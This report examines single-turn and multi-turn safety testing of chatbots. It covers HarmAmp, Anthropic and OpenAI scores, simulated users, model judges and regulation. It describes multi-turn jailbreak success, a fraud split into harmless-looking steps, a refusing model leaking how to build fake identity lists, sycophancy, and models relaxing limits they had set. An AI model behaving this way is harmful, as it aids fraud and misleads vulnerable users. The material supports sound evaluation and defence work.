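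Again, the researchers compared one conversation with another, not with static text. The closest comparison between conversation and static text comes from a neighboring subject, vaccine hesitancy. Sehgal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 930 parents who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine to talk to a chatbot, read official health material or receive nothing. The chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with nothing, but they did no better than the official material, and one did worse. The chatbots' effect had faded after 15 days, while the effect of the official material was still present after 45.

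The vaccine result is evidence that conversation adds little when good written material exists, but vaccine hesitancy is very different from political violence. None of these experiments involved people planning to hurt anyone, and someone who has chosen a target may not agree to a debate. The participants also talked to models that had been instructed to argue. A lonely person using a companion app is more likely to get agreement, as Chail did.

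### Why case files cannot give a multiplier

Case files contain only people who became violent, so they can't show how often either static material or a chatbot leads to violence. Even the simpler question of whether chatbot users are more likely to attack than other people requires a comparison group:

odds ratio = (attackers who used chatbots ÷ attackers who did not) ÷ (similar people who used chatbots ÷ similar people who did not)

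Suppose 60 of 100 attackers had used a chatbot. The table shows how the answer changes with the share of similar people who also use one.

| Chatbot use among similar people | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.25 |
| 60% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.38 |

The same hundred files could therefore make chatbots look dangerous, irrelevant or protective, depending on the rate of chatbot use they are compared with. Attackers should be compared with people of the same age who have similar grievances and are equally isolated, but nobody has measured how much those people use chatbots. Comparing attackers with the whole population would probably exaggerate the risk, because many attackers are young and young people use chatbots more. A rising number of cases involving chatbots does not by itself show rising danger, because as chatbots replace search engines for ordinary tasks, they will turn up in more attackers'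 histories.

Even a good odds ratio would not separate the effect of conversation from those of content and choice.

In another December article, GNET (2025) calls radicalization by chatbot "exceedingly rare" but far more likely than someone committing violence because of the film *Taxi Driver*, which helped inspire the man who shot President Reagan in 1981. The available counts don't support this claim, though it seems intuitively right. At the time, GNET knew of one confirmed chatbot case among hundreds of millions of users, while the film had one famous case among an audience that was probably in the tens of millions. Those figures would make the film the more dangerous of the two, but one case on each side is far too few for a comparison.

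The files are also a biased sample of the attackers. A chatbot service can keep a dated copy of every message, whereas a borrowed book or a conversation in a car may leave no trace, so investigators can easily overestimate the chatbot's role in an attacker's preparation. Other chatbot conversations never come to light because the user ran an open model on his own computer or deleted everything. Journalists and lawyers choose the most shocking passages from the logs that remain. Cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of an attack are usually missing from the files because no crime took place.

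AI companies have the best data for comparing users who became violent with users who didn't. They flag accounts for violent content, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and most of those users presumably never attack anyone. Independent researchers could compare the conversations of these users with those of the few who did attack, matching users by their first messages. The results wouldn't cover books or websites, but they could show whether a chatbot's agreement tends to precede violence among people who began with similar thoughts.

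## Why single-turn and multi-turn safety scores differ

Tech Against Terrorism gave each of 27 models one chance to answer each prompt, but GAO's investigators kept talking after the chatbots refused. Most published safety scores come from single-turn tests like Tech Against Terrorism's. When developers test the same model over whole conversations, it usually looks much less safe. Conversation may weaken the model's safeguards, or longer conversations may give the model more opportunities to fail.

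### One prompt and one reply

A single-turn test sends a model a fixed list of prompts, each in a new chat, and records whether each reply gives harmful help. The score is a percentage of replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports such a test, covering 16 subjects in seven languages. A second list of sensitive but harmless prompts shows whether the model is scoring well just by refusing everything.

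Single-turn tests take little work because each prompt needs only one reply and one grade. A ten-turn conversation needs ten replies, someone to write the user's ten messages, and a grader to read the whole exchange.

Single-turn tests are easy to repeat and compare, since anyone can send the same prompts to next year's model. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so two models soon receive different prompts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that multi-turn results depend on how many turns the testers allow, when they stop and how they judge success. Two laboratories could therefore report very different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

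Multi-turn scores are also less precise, because multi-turn tests take more resources to run. Fable 5.1's single-turn score on suicide and self-harm has a margin of error of 0.34 percentage points, while its multi-turn score has a margin of 14 points, about what 50 independent conversations would give. A test that imprecise can't show a developer whether a change in training made the model slightly worse.

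A single-turn score measures only how a model responds to a request with no conversation history, so it is indirect evidence of how the model would respond to the same request on turn ten.

### More replies, more chances to fail

Suppose each reply has the same small chance *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it. Over *n* replies:

chance of at least one harmful reply = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that gives a safe reply 99% of the time has a 7.7% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in an 8-turn conversation. In a 50-turn conversation the chance is 39.5%, even though the model is no more likely to fail on the last turn than on the first.

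If this were the whole explanation, interactivity would not add to the failure rate, because 50 unrelated prompts in separate chats would produce just as many failures. Developers could then estimate the risk of a long conversation from a single-turn test. Long conversations could still endanger users, because one harmful reply in 50 can hurt someone in crisis even if the model's safeguards stay equally strong throughout.

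Studies of deliberate attacks on safeguards often report much higher success over several turns than in one, and repeated attempts can account for much of the difference. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% in a single turn and 86% within five turns. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, so repetition alone could produce this gap, although the paper suggests that long exchanges weaken a model's defenses. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) found peak success rates of 77.4% for conversations of up to three turns and 73.1% for single prompts that could be longer.

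The formula behind this argument assumes that every request is equally likely to get through, which is rarely true. If a model always answered 35% of the requests and always refused the rest, five attempts at each would still succeed only 35% of the time. So 88% is the most that independent attempts at that rate could achieve, and some of the observed 86% may come from the conversation itself. Three turns are also too few to reveal much about gradual erosion. Attackers need only one success, so their results may not apply to a distressed user who isn't trying to get around anything.

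A failure rate that rises with each turn would be better evidence of erosion. Researchers can measure this rate by taking the conversations with no failure so far and calculating what share fail on the next turn. If the rate began at 1% and rose by one percentage point per turn, 31% of eight-turn conversations would contain a failure, compared with 7.7% if it stayed at 1%.

This measurement is also biased, because the conversations most likely to go wrong tend to fail early, so the ones that remain are safer than average. The failure rate could therefore stay flat even if risk rises within each conversation. But a rising rate may only mean that the user is pushing harder, as in SIM-VAIL. *DelusionEval* kept the user's messages the same, so it is better evidence that the risk comes from more than repeated chances to fail.

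### HarmAmp and its 132 harmful goals

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, gave models the same harmful goals in one prompt and over several turns. Their benchmark, HarmAmp, began with requests from two existing single-turn benchmarks. A malicious request had to meet three conditions to qualify:

- a model could help with it substantially more than a web search could
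- the result would be something usable, such as working code or a strategy for a particular target
- the task divided naturally into at least three stages

Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened the requests and rewrote some that didn't qualify, and the researchers checked its work. The process discarded a quarter of the malicious requests. Of the 432 that remained, 242 had been rewritten.

Claude then expanded each goal into a plan with an average of 4.2 steps. In nearly two-thirds of the plans, the model mainly supplied knowledge or skills that a novice lacked. In the others, it mainly analyzed information about a target or helped repeat a harmful operation on a larger scale.

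In the single-turn version, the model received the whole goal in one prompt. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user followed the plan and based each message on the model's earlier replies. A separate model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the share of 132 malicious goals that led to a harmful answer. Its last column shows the result of applying the repeated-chances formula to the single-turn rate, assuming 4.2 turns.

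| Model | One prompt | Several turns | Predicted by repeated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% | 0% |

Repeated chances at the single-prompt failure rate clearly can't explain the results for Llama and Qwen, because conversations would have needed about 19 turns for Llama and 73 for Qwen to reach the observed failure rates. The case is weaker for GPT-5-mini, because a model with a true failure rate of 2.8% could produce no failures in 132 prompts by luck. Over 4.2 turns, that rate would produce failures in about 11% of conversations, not far below the observed 14%.

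Ratios are a poor summary of these results. The multi-turn rate is 8.8 times the single-turn rate for Llama and 56 times for Qwen, although Llama's rate rose by more percentage points. The ratio is undefined for GPT-5-mini because its single-turn rate is zero.

The size of the gap also depends on how Guo and colleagues built the test. They selected goals that need several steps, which excludes requests such as one for a single insulting message, so the results don't apply to harmful requests in general. This selection makes sense for studying conversation, but it also makes a difference between single-turn and multi-turn scores more likely.

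A bigger problem is that the single prompt states the whole harmful goal openly, which makes it especially easy to refuse. The multi-turn version changes both the number of turns and how openly the user describes the goal. To separate these effects, researchers could send each step of the plan in its own new chat. If the models answered the steps just as readily, the gap would come from splitting the goal rather than from the conversation itself.

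The simulated user also had a plan drafted by a capable model, which a real novice would lack. Someone who doesn't know how to divide a task into steps may ask for the whole thing and get a refusal. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can't capture the variety of real adversaries, and suggest pairing people of different skill levels with chatbots. Their scores also don't measure uplift, because a harmful answer doesn't necessarily make the user better at causing harm.

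Finally, all three models are well behind those of late 2026, and two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, are small. GPT-5-mini, the most capable of the three, had the smallest gap in percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results give little reason to assume a current leading model would fail as often as Llama did.

### What developers publish

Developers' own tests cover newer models, but their single-turn and multi-turn versions are less closely matched than HarmAmp's. In December 2025 Anthropic published single-turn and multi-turn scores for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its September 2026 system card added newer models and scores for other subjects. The table shows how often each model responded acceptably without the standing instructions Anthropic uses in its own app. For single prompts about self-harm, the table includes only requests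 that posed a clear or potential risk.

| Model and subject | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, self-harm | 97.2% | 56% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, self-harm | 98.7% | 78% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, self-harm | 98.6% | 86% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, self-harm | 99.28% | 69% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, self-harm | 99.30% | 60% | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, child safety | 99.90% | 84% | 174 |
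| Claude Fable 5.1, elections | 99.67% | 90% | 32 |

The last column shows how long the conversations would have to be for repeated chances alone to explain the multi-turn score. For Opus 4.5, 11 turns would be enough, so repeated chances may fully explain its score. For Fable 5.1, it would take 73 turns on self-harm and 174 on child safety. Unless the test conversations were extremely long, something else lowered those scores.

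Stricter grading of conversations may explain part of the difference. A single reply passes if it doesn't facilitate the harm, but a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. In the 2025 test, graders also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. A conversation could fail because the model was clumsy, so a score of 60% does not mean that 40% of the conversations were dangerous.

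The multi-turn prompts are also harder. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of the user's personality, goals and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Nobody has shown that the same model would score 99% on those messages if they arrived one at a time. The format, the difficulty and the standard all change together, so the pairs of scores can't show how much interactivity multiplies risk.

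Scores for different years are also hard to compare because Anthropic updates its tests between releases and the later results have wide margins of error. The drop from 86% for Opus 4.5 to 60% for Fable 5.1 therefore may not mean that Claude became less safe. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so even the September scores do not cover its newest model.

Comparing scores within one set of tests is more useful than comparing them across sets. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the single-turn score rose by 1.4 points and the multi-turn score by 30. A developer who looked only at single-turn scores would have missed most of the improvement, because the older model's single-turn score was already close to the maximum.

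The same thing happened when Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its app's standing instructions, known as a system prompt. On self-harm, the instructions raised the single-turn score from 99.30% to 100% and the multi-turn score from 60% to 94%. On child safety, they raised the multi-turn score from 84% to 100%. The multi-turn score on elections did not improve and was 90% without the instructions and 88% with them.

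Much of the self-harm gap disappeared when the same model received better instructions, which suggests that long conversations don't inevitably defeat a model's safeguards. However, other companies can build products on Claude without Anthropic's instructions, and their users may get replies closer to those that got the lower score. Anthropic ran both versions of the test without the additional monitoring it uses in its products, so neither score fully describes what users experience.

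Scores from different companies are even less comparable. OpenAI built its October 2025 tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. On self-harm intent, GPT-5's score rose from 87.4% for the August version to 93.3% for the October version. Comparing that 93.3% with Anthropic's 99.3% would mostly reflect differences in how difficult the prompts were.

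### Goals split into innocent parts

Much of HarmAmp's large gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores probably comes from splitting a harmful task into requests that look harmless. A swindler who wants to impersonate a bank might ask a chatbot what older customers worry about, then for a reassuring way to explain a security check, and finally for a polite reply to someone who hesitates. A bank's training department could make the same requests. If the swindler announced the fraud in his first message, the chatbot would probably refuse.

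Splitting a goal into separate questions does not depend on interactivity, since someone planning a fraud could ask each question in a new chat. The model would then be even less likely to detect the fraud. Within one conversation, it can consider each request alongside the earlier ones, which together give more evidence of the user's purpose than any single prompt. Conversation can therefore limit this kind of harm if the model uses that evidence.

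Guo and colleagues trained a small monitor, TrajSafe, to read the conversation without being told the user's goal. It could instruct the chatbot to ask about the user's intentions, steer toward a safer task or refuse. With the monitor, the rate of harmful answers in multi-turn conversations fell from 86.36% to 9.85% for Llama and from 42.42% to 0.76% for Qwen, matching their rates for single prompts. For GPT-5-mini, it fell from 14.39% to 0.76%.

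Access to the history was not enough by itself, since Llama Guard 3, a standard filter, read the same conversations but left Llama's rate above 50%. TrajSafe had also been trained on scenarios built in the same way as the test. On goals from a different benchmark, it still reduced Llama's rate from 73% to 15%. With TrajSafe, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose modestly, from 8.9% to 11.6%.

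Claude sometimes makes these distinctions without a separate monitor. In tests involving influence campaigns, it helped with ordinary messaging but refused to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made fake accounts look independent. A single-turn test can't measure whether a model recognizes how a series of requests fits together.

### The weight of earlier replies

A model's own earlier replies can also make it less safe, as they seem to have done in the delusional conversations. Anthropic tested this by having newer models continue real conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm in which older Claude models had sometimes replied badly. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of these conversations, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5.

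Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did worse here than in the conversations with simulated users, as expected if a bad history leads a model to behave badly. But Opus 4.5 did slightly better, scoring 91% rather than 86%. The conversations and standards differed, so these numbers can't isolate the effect of history, but they do show that a model can recover from a predecessor's mistakes.

The results for sycophancy were much worse. When the models continued conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The company attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasized disagreement, which some testers found excessive. A model that is pleasant to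 talk to may therefore be harder to correct once it has become too agreeable.

Anthropic's reviewers saw a related weakness in Mythos 5.1 in 2026. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. A single-turn test can't detect a relaxed limit, because there is no earlier turn in which the model could have set one. The reviewers said these patterns were not widespread, and the app's instructions reduced them.

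Extra context can also improve a reply. A question about medication doses means something different after the user has described wanting to die. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-severity cases where the danger came from the broader context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI has also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. If people follow them, they should reduce harm whether the problem is the growing conversation history or just the number of replies.

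### Harm in the sum of acceptable replies

Sometimes a conversation is harmful even though no single reply is clearly bad. GAO's investigators, for example, may have pieced together a feasible plan from ChatGPT replies that OpenAI considers acceptable. A grader who looks only for the worst reply would miss this kind of harm.

A model can reveal useful information over several turns even while refusing. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user repeatedly reworded a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Mythos 5.1 kept refusing, but its explanations described how someone could build such a list. Anthropic acknowledges that this could make the task easier.

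In conversations about distress, Mythos 5.1 sometimes agreed that a user's fears about seeking help were reasonable, or slightly amplified bad experiences with crisis services. It did so only in replies that also discouraged self-harm and recommended human support, so each reply might pass a single-turn test. Over a long conversation, though, such statements could leave a user thinking that asking for help is pointless. Anthropic considers them undesirable regardless of the rest of the reply.

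Graders have to decide how much partial help is too much. In its new multi-turn test of influence operations, Anthropic counts any partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model never completes the request. The test includes ordinary-looking tasks such as fixing code, editing text and sorting posts. This standard catches harm that a reply-by-reply test would miss, but it also lowers a model's score even when the model's behavior hasn't changed.

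## How to test a whole conversation

A test can run for many turns and still miss a harm. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply would pass a safety test, but she slowly comes to depend on the companion and lets it shape her decisions. A careful reader of the transcript might find nothing wrong, because the harm is in how the student has changed.

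Some researchers argue that most current tests have three faults. The tests score single replies rather than whole conversations. They assume one kind of user, although people of different ages, dialects and expertise write differently and may get different answers. They also measure what the model writes instead of how it affects the person reading it.

The first of their three proposed principles is to build each test around a realistic purpose and way of using the chatbot. Someone who gives it a task faces different risks from someone who chats with it for company, even with the same model.

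Next, testers should spell out how the model's behavior could harm the person, and then measure that harm. If they worry that very warm replies make people neglect their friends, they should vary the warmth and measure how much time people spend with friends. Counting warm replies wouldn't show whether that time changed.

The last principle is about how much to involve real people. Testers can simulate users, study existing chat logs or run a trial, and each option has drawbacks in realism, control, cost or safety.

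### A language model in the user's place

As in SIM-VAIL, testers give a language model a written profile of a user, have it play that user in a conversation with the chatbot, and usually have another model score the chatbot's replies. They can reuse the same profiles to test other chatbots. Because no real user is at risk, they can also study situations in which it would be wrong to place a person.

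Simulated users can behave differently from real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 real conversations and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words over about seven turns. GPT-5.2, playing a person suited to the task, wrote 2,102 words over the same number of turns, while one simulator trained on real chats wrote only 90. Simulated users also tended to give more praise, reveal more about themselves and make fewer grammatical mistakes than real users.

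Such differences can change a test's result. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-service agent with 451 people and 31 user simulators on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People held back details and lost patience, while the simulators gave the agent the information it needed without being asked.

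Neither study concerned safety, but the same habit could matter a great deal there. A simulated user who explains her despair in full sentences makes the danger easy to spot. But psychiatrists know that some of their highest-risk patients say the least, as Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a *JMIR Mental Health* proposal for testing chatbots.

Safety testers often add a bias in the other direction by telling the simulated user to keep pushing until the chatbot fails, as in SIM-VAIL. The simulated user may then be both easier to understand and far more persistent than a real person, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

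A subtler problem in tests of sycophancy is that simulated users may not push back as real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator running on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

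That simulator responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that a model judge considered false, the simulated user objected 58% of the time, even though the claim was supposed to be her own. In a test for delusions, a user like that might talk herself out of the delusion and break the loop the testers wanted to observe. Simulators running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement much as real users did, though they pushed back too often overall. Testers therefore have to check the simulator they use.

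Asking people whether a conversation looks real is a weak check, because each message can be believable when the whole set is not. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that the doctors who reviewed SIM-VAIL's exchanges called only 1% of them clearly artificial. But a patient could plausibly write 300 careful words, and a thousand patients would not all do so. Liu and colleagues therefore compare whole sets of conversations.

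Rewriting the simulator's instructions may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues added the differences they had found to one simulator's instructions, some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall. They suggest running the full test with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller part of it, to see whether the chatbots rank in the same order.

Those people should be a varied group. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which also used shopping tasks, changing the model that played the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users matched real users least well when the real users spoke Indian English or African American English. A chatbot could therefore look safe in simulation and still misunderstand many of the people who use it.

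### Reading real conversations

Chat logs are realistic because real people wrote them for their own reasons. Researchers label the messages, count how often a behavior occurs, and look at what tends to follow it. If users also answer surveys, researchers can compare the chats with how the users were doing. With millions of conversations, they can find events too rare to appear in a trial.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned the conversations at random. If lonely people get warmer replies because they write more emotional messages, warmth and loneliness will be correlated even if warmth does no harm. The studies of delusional chats had this problem.

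Public collections are also unrepresentative. WildChat, which Huang used, as did Liu and colleagues, contains conversations that people agreed to share, and someone discussing suicide or a crime is less likely to agree. Developers hold much fuller records but have commercial and privacy reasons not to release them. Removing names only partly protects privacy, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in enough detail for someone to recognize them. They also write about relatives who never agreed to have their information shared.

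Even a complete transcript leaves out the user's state of mind. A person in crisis and a person who is calm can write the same alarming sentence. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to report suspected cases, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link these where possible to health records, such as hospital admissions and changes in medication. They would store identifying details separately and allow access only through secure research systems. The linked records could show what happened to people after the chat ended. To learn how common such cases are, researchers would also need records from chatbot users who stayed well.

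### Trials with people

Of these methods, only a trial can show directly that a conversation changed someone. Researchers can compare what people believe and do after talking to different versions of a chatbot, or after reading a text with the same content.

Researchers can't set out to cause the harm they want to measure. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* therefore used fictional investment funds, health supplements and nonprofits in its studies. An ethics board chaired by outside academics supervised the work. Afterward, participants watched a video explaining the deception and took a compulsory quiz to show they had understood it. These protections are sensible, but they mean the experiments can't show whether a chatbot could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

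Rare harms are also hard to study in a trial. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a serious crisis over the course of a trial, and a bad chatbot doubles that rate. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to let the crises happen, which no ethics board should allow.

Trials therefore have to measure something milder that comes earlier. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are, and how much they want to keep talking. Researchers could also ask participants how they slept that night. Researchers still need to show that these milder measures predict delusions, because people can become more certain without becoming delusional.

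Most trials also last a single session, and online testing platforms are mostly built for that. Studying harm that takes months to develop would require repeated contact with the same people, which costs more, and some participants would drop out. Those who leave may be the ones who disliked the chatbot or the ones it affected most.

### Judges that are also models

Simulations and log studies can produce far more text than people can read, so testers usually have a language model score it. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations that include images, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with manual safety judgments in 269 of 300 cases, or 89.7%. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the conversations were safe. If 90% were, a judge that approved everything would do just as well.

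In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six older models judge the same replies in six languages. They measured agreement with a score that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. On advice in fields such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time but scored only 0.09, because it had called almost everything safe. The judges were generally more consistent about violence and other obvious harms.

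That is awkward for testing conversations, where the harm is often subtle. Long conversations may also confuse the judge. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares 855 pairs of replies by AI agents, with one reply in each pair written with stored memories and the other without. The table shows how many of them a person and a model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, considered unsafe.

| Who judged | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | Increase |
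|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 83 | 177 | 94 |
| Model | 114 | 287 | 173 |

Memory did make the agents less safe, but the judge's mistakes account for nearly half of the measured increase in unsafe replies. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe replies written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. That judge is old, and newer ones may do better. But a judge that wrongly flags more replies as the history grows would make a chatbot seem to become less safe even if its behavior stayed the same. Testers can guard against this by checking separate samples by hand from early and late in the conversation.

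### The worst reply, the last reply or the trajectory

Suppose two chatbots each have a ten-turn conversation with the same simulated user, and a judge scores every reply from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). These scores are invented:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbot B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

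Chatbots A and B both average 3, and the worst reply from each scores 6. But A starts badly and improves, while B starts well and gets steadily worse. B is better for someone who asks one question and leaves, but A is probably much better for someone who talks all night.

How to score a conversation depends on the harm. For weapons, the worst reply matters most, because one complete answer may be all someone needs, even if the chatbot refuses afterward. If the harm comes from combining partial answers, the judge has to assess everything the user has by the end. For delusions and dependence, the way replies change over the conversation is more informative, since the damage may come from many replies that each look fairly harmless. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes how a chatbot can gradually give too much reassurance or begin to sound like a doctor in charge of the case.

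Scoring only the last reply can be badly misleading. A chatbot may encourage a delusion for nine turns and end by recommending a therapist. It may also refuse to continue as soon as someone mentions suicide, which looks safe when scored alone. Morrin and colleagues compare such a refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Research on therapy and crisis lines suggests that ending a conversation suddenly can do harm, though this has not been shown for chatbots.

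One proposal is for testers to score the whole dialogue and report what happens on each turn. The report would show when the chatbot first confirmed a delusion, when it first suggested help, and whether it kept suggesting help. One test, Psychosis-bench, already works roughly like this. Over 12 turns, a judge records whether the chatbot challenges, continues or amplifies a delusion, how far it assists with harm, and whether it offers help.

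Testers can also record the turn on which the first seriously harmful reply appears. In the example, if a score of 4 counts as serious, Chatbot A fails on turn 1 and Chatbot B on turn 7. Medical researchers use the same approach to study how long patients survive. It works even when some conversations end without a failure, so testers don't have to invent scores for turns that never took place. But B would rank as safer on this measure, because A's recovery isn't counted. The measure therefore works best alongside the full trajectory.

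Many multi-turn tests stop after five turns, but harmful conversations can run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks. Over the first five turns, Chatbot A averages 4.8 and Chatbot B averages 1.2, so a five-turn test would lead evaluators to choose the one that is getting worse.

Morrin and colleagues therefore want testers to calibrate short tests against longer ones. A developer could run a few very long conversations with each new model and check whether the early scores predict the later ones. If they do, the short test is a reasonable substitute; otherwise the developer needs longer tests, at least for the kinds of user whose conversations go wrong late.

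OpenAI came close to this in October 2025, when it published a graph of how often GPT-5 replied well about suicide and self-harm as test conversations grew to 40 turns. The August version got worse with more messages, while the October version stayed fairly steady. Anthropic's multi-turn tests that December seem to have lasted about 15 turns. They gave only one overall score per model, which can't show whether a model resembles Chatbot A or Chatbot B.

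### Manipulative replies and their effects

The Google DeepMind studies suggest that testers can't infer the effect on people by counting manipulative replies. As described earlier, the share of replies that used manipulative tactics more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but the model didn't change more people's minds about public policy.

Some tactics may backfire. Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. A simple count of tactics adds these together, so a model that relied on guilt could score as more dangerous than one that used a more effective tactic. These are only correlations, though, and the model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

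The other reason is that a model can persuade without any of these tactics. Earlier experiments found that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many facts, some of them false. A judge looking for threats and appeals to guilt would give a good score to a calm but inaccurate response.

Tests without human participants can therefore show how often a model tries to manipulate, but not how well its attempts work. The attempts are still worth measuring, since trying to bypass someone's judgment is wrong even when it fails. But the DeepMind model used manipulative tactics more often in artificial dialogues than with real people, so simulated users may distort the count of attempts.

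### Who runs these tests, and who has to

At the end of 2026, developers do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic's system cards include multi-turn scores on subjects such as self-harm and elections, and Google reported results from its manipulation trials in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can test a model before release and use real chats, but they decide which results to publish.

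The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for the SIM-VAIL simulations and employs two of the study's authors, but it did not run the experiments. University groups did most of the work on simulated users discussed above, though some have ties to the industry. Microsoft's AI division funded the doctors' ratings in SIM-VAIL and employs one of its lead authors, and Ibrahim's co-authors include staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but most of the people with access to the best data have a stake in the results.

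The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest thing to a general requirement, though it is a voluntary way to meet obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), other adversarial testing and simulations among the ways to assess these models' risks. These methods can involve long conversations but don't have to.

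The code's Appendix 3.2 provides a stronger argument for multi-turn tests. It says tests must match "the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). People use chatbots in conversations, and people who misuse them try again after a refusal, so a developer that tested only single replies would struggle to show that it had met this standard. But the passage doesn't specify a number of turns, and its examples are about things like computing power, tools and prompts.

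The code also covers only some of the relevant harms. A report by the EU's Joint Research Centre lists the code's main risks as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A chatbot that gradually worsens a user's depression does not fit easily under any of them. The AI Act bans manipulative systems only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and a count of manipulative replies would not show such harm or its likelihood.

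American states have moved faster on companion chatbots, but their early laws regulate the product rather than how it is tested. California's SB 243 and a similar New York law, both passed in 2025, require operators to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also require reminders every three hours in long sessions, which in California apply to users known to be minors. Neither law, as passed, requires operators to test conversations of any particular length, so an operator could comply with a protocol that works at first but fails by the fiftieth message.

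### What single-turn tests are still good for

Single-turn tests are still worth keeping because they are the quickest to run and the easiest to compare. Morrin and colleagues criticize scoring one reply at a time, but still consider such checks essential for immediate dangers. If a model will explain how to make a poison in its first reply, testers can discover that without simulating a long conversation.

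The Joint Research Centre sensibly recommends testing models in tiers, with cheaper tests first and the more rigorous and costly ones reserved for certain models. But if developers used only single-turn scores to decide which models go further, a model like Chatbot B would never reach the second tier. They would also need to run longer tests on a random sample of the models that passed.

Single-turn tests could also become more useful once trials have shown which replies do harm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest turning such findings into fixed tests. Suppose a trial showed that people become more certain of a false belief when a chatbot praises them for noticing what others miss. A developer could then check thousands of replies for that kind of praise without putting anyone else at risk, and would have evidence from the trial that the praise is harmful.

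The test can also include a long history, as *DelusionEval* does. This keeps the speed of a single-turn test, but it can't show how the user would have responded.

Such tests would need regular updates, because once developers train a model on a fixed set of prompts, its score can improve without the model becoming safer in general. A pattern that harms people in one country also may not have the same effect elsewhere. In the DeepMind studies, results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a reply pattern tested only on Americans would need to be tested again in India before anyone relied on the results there.
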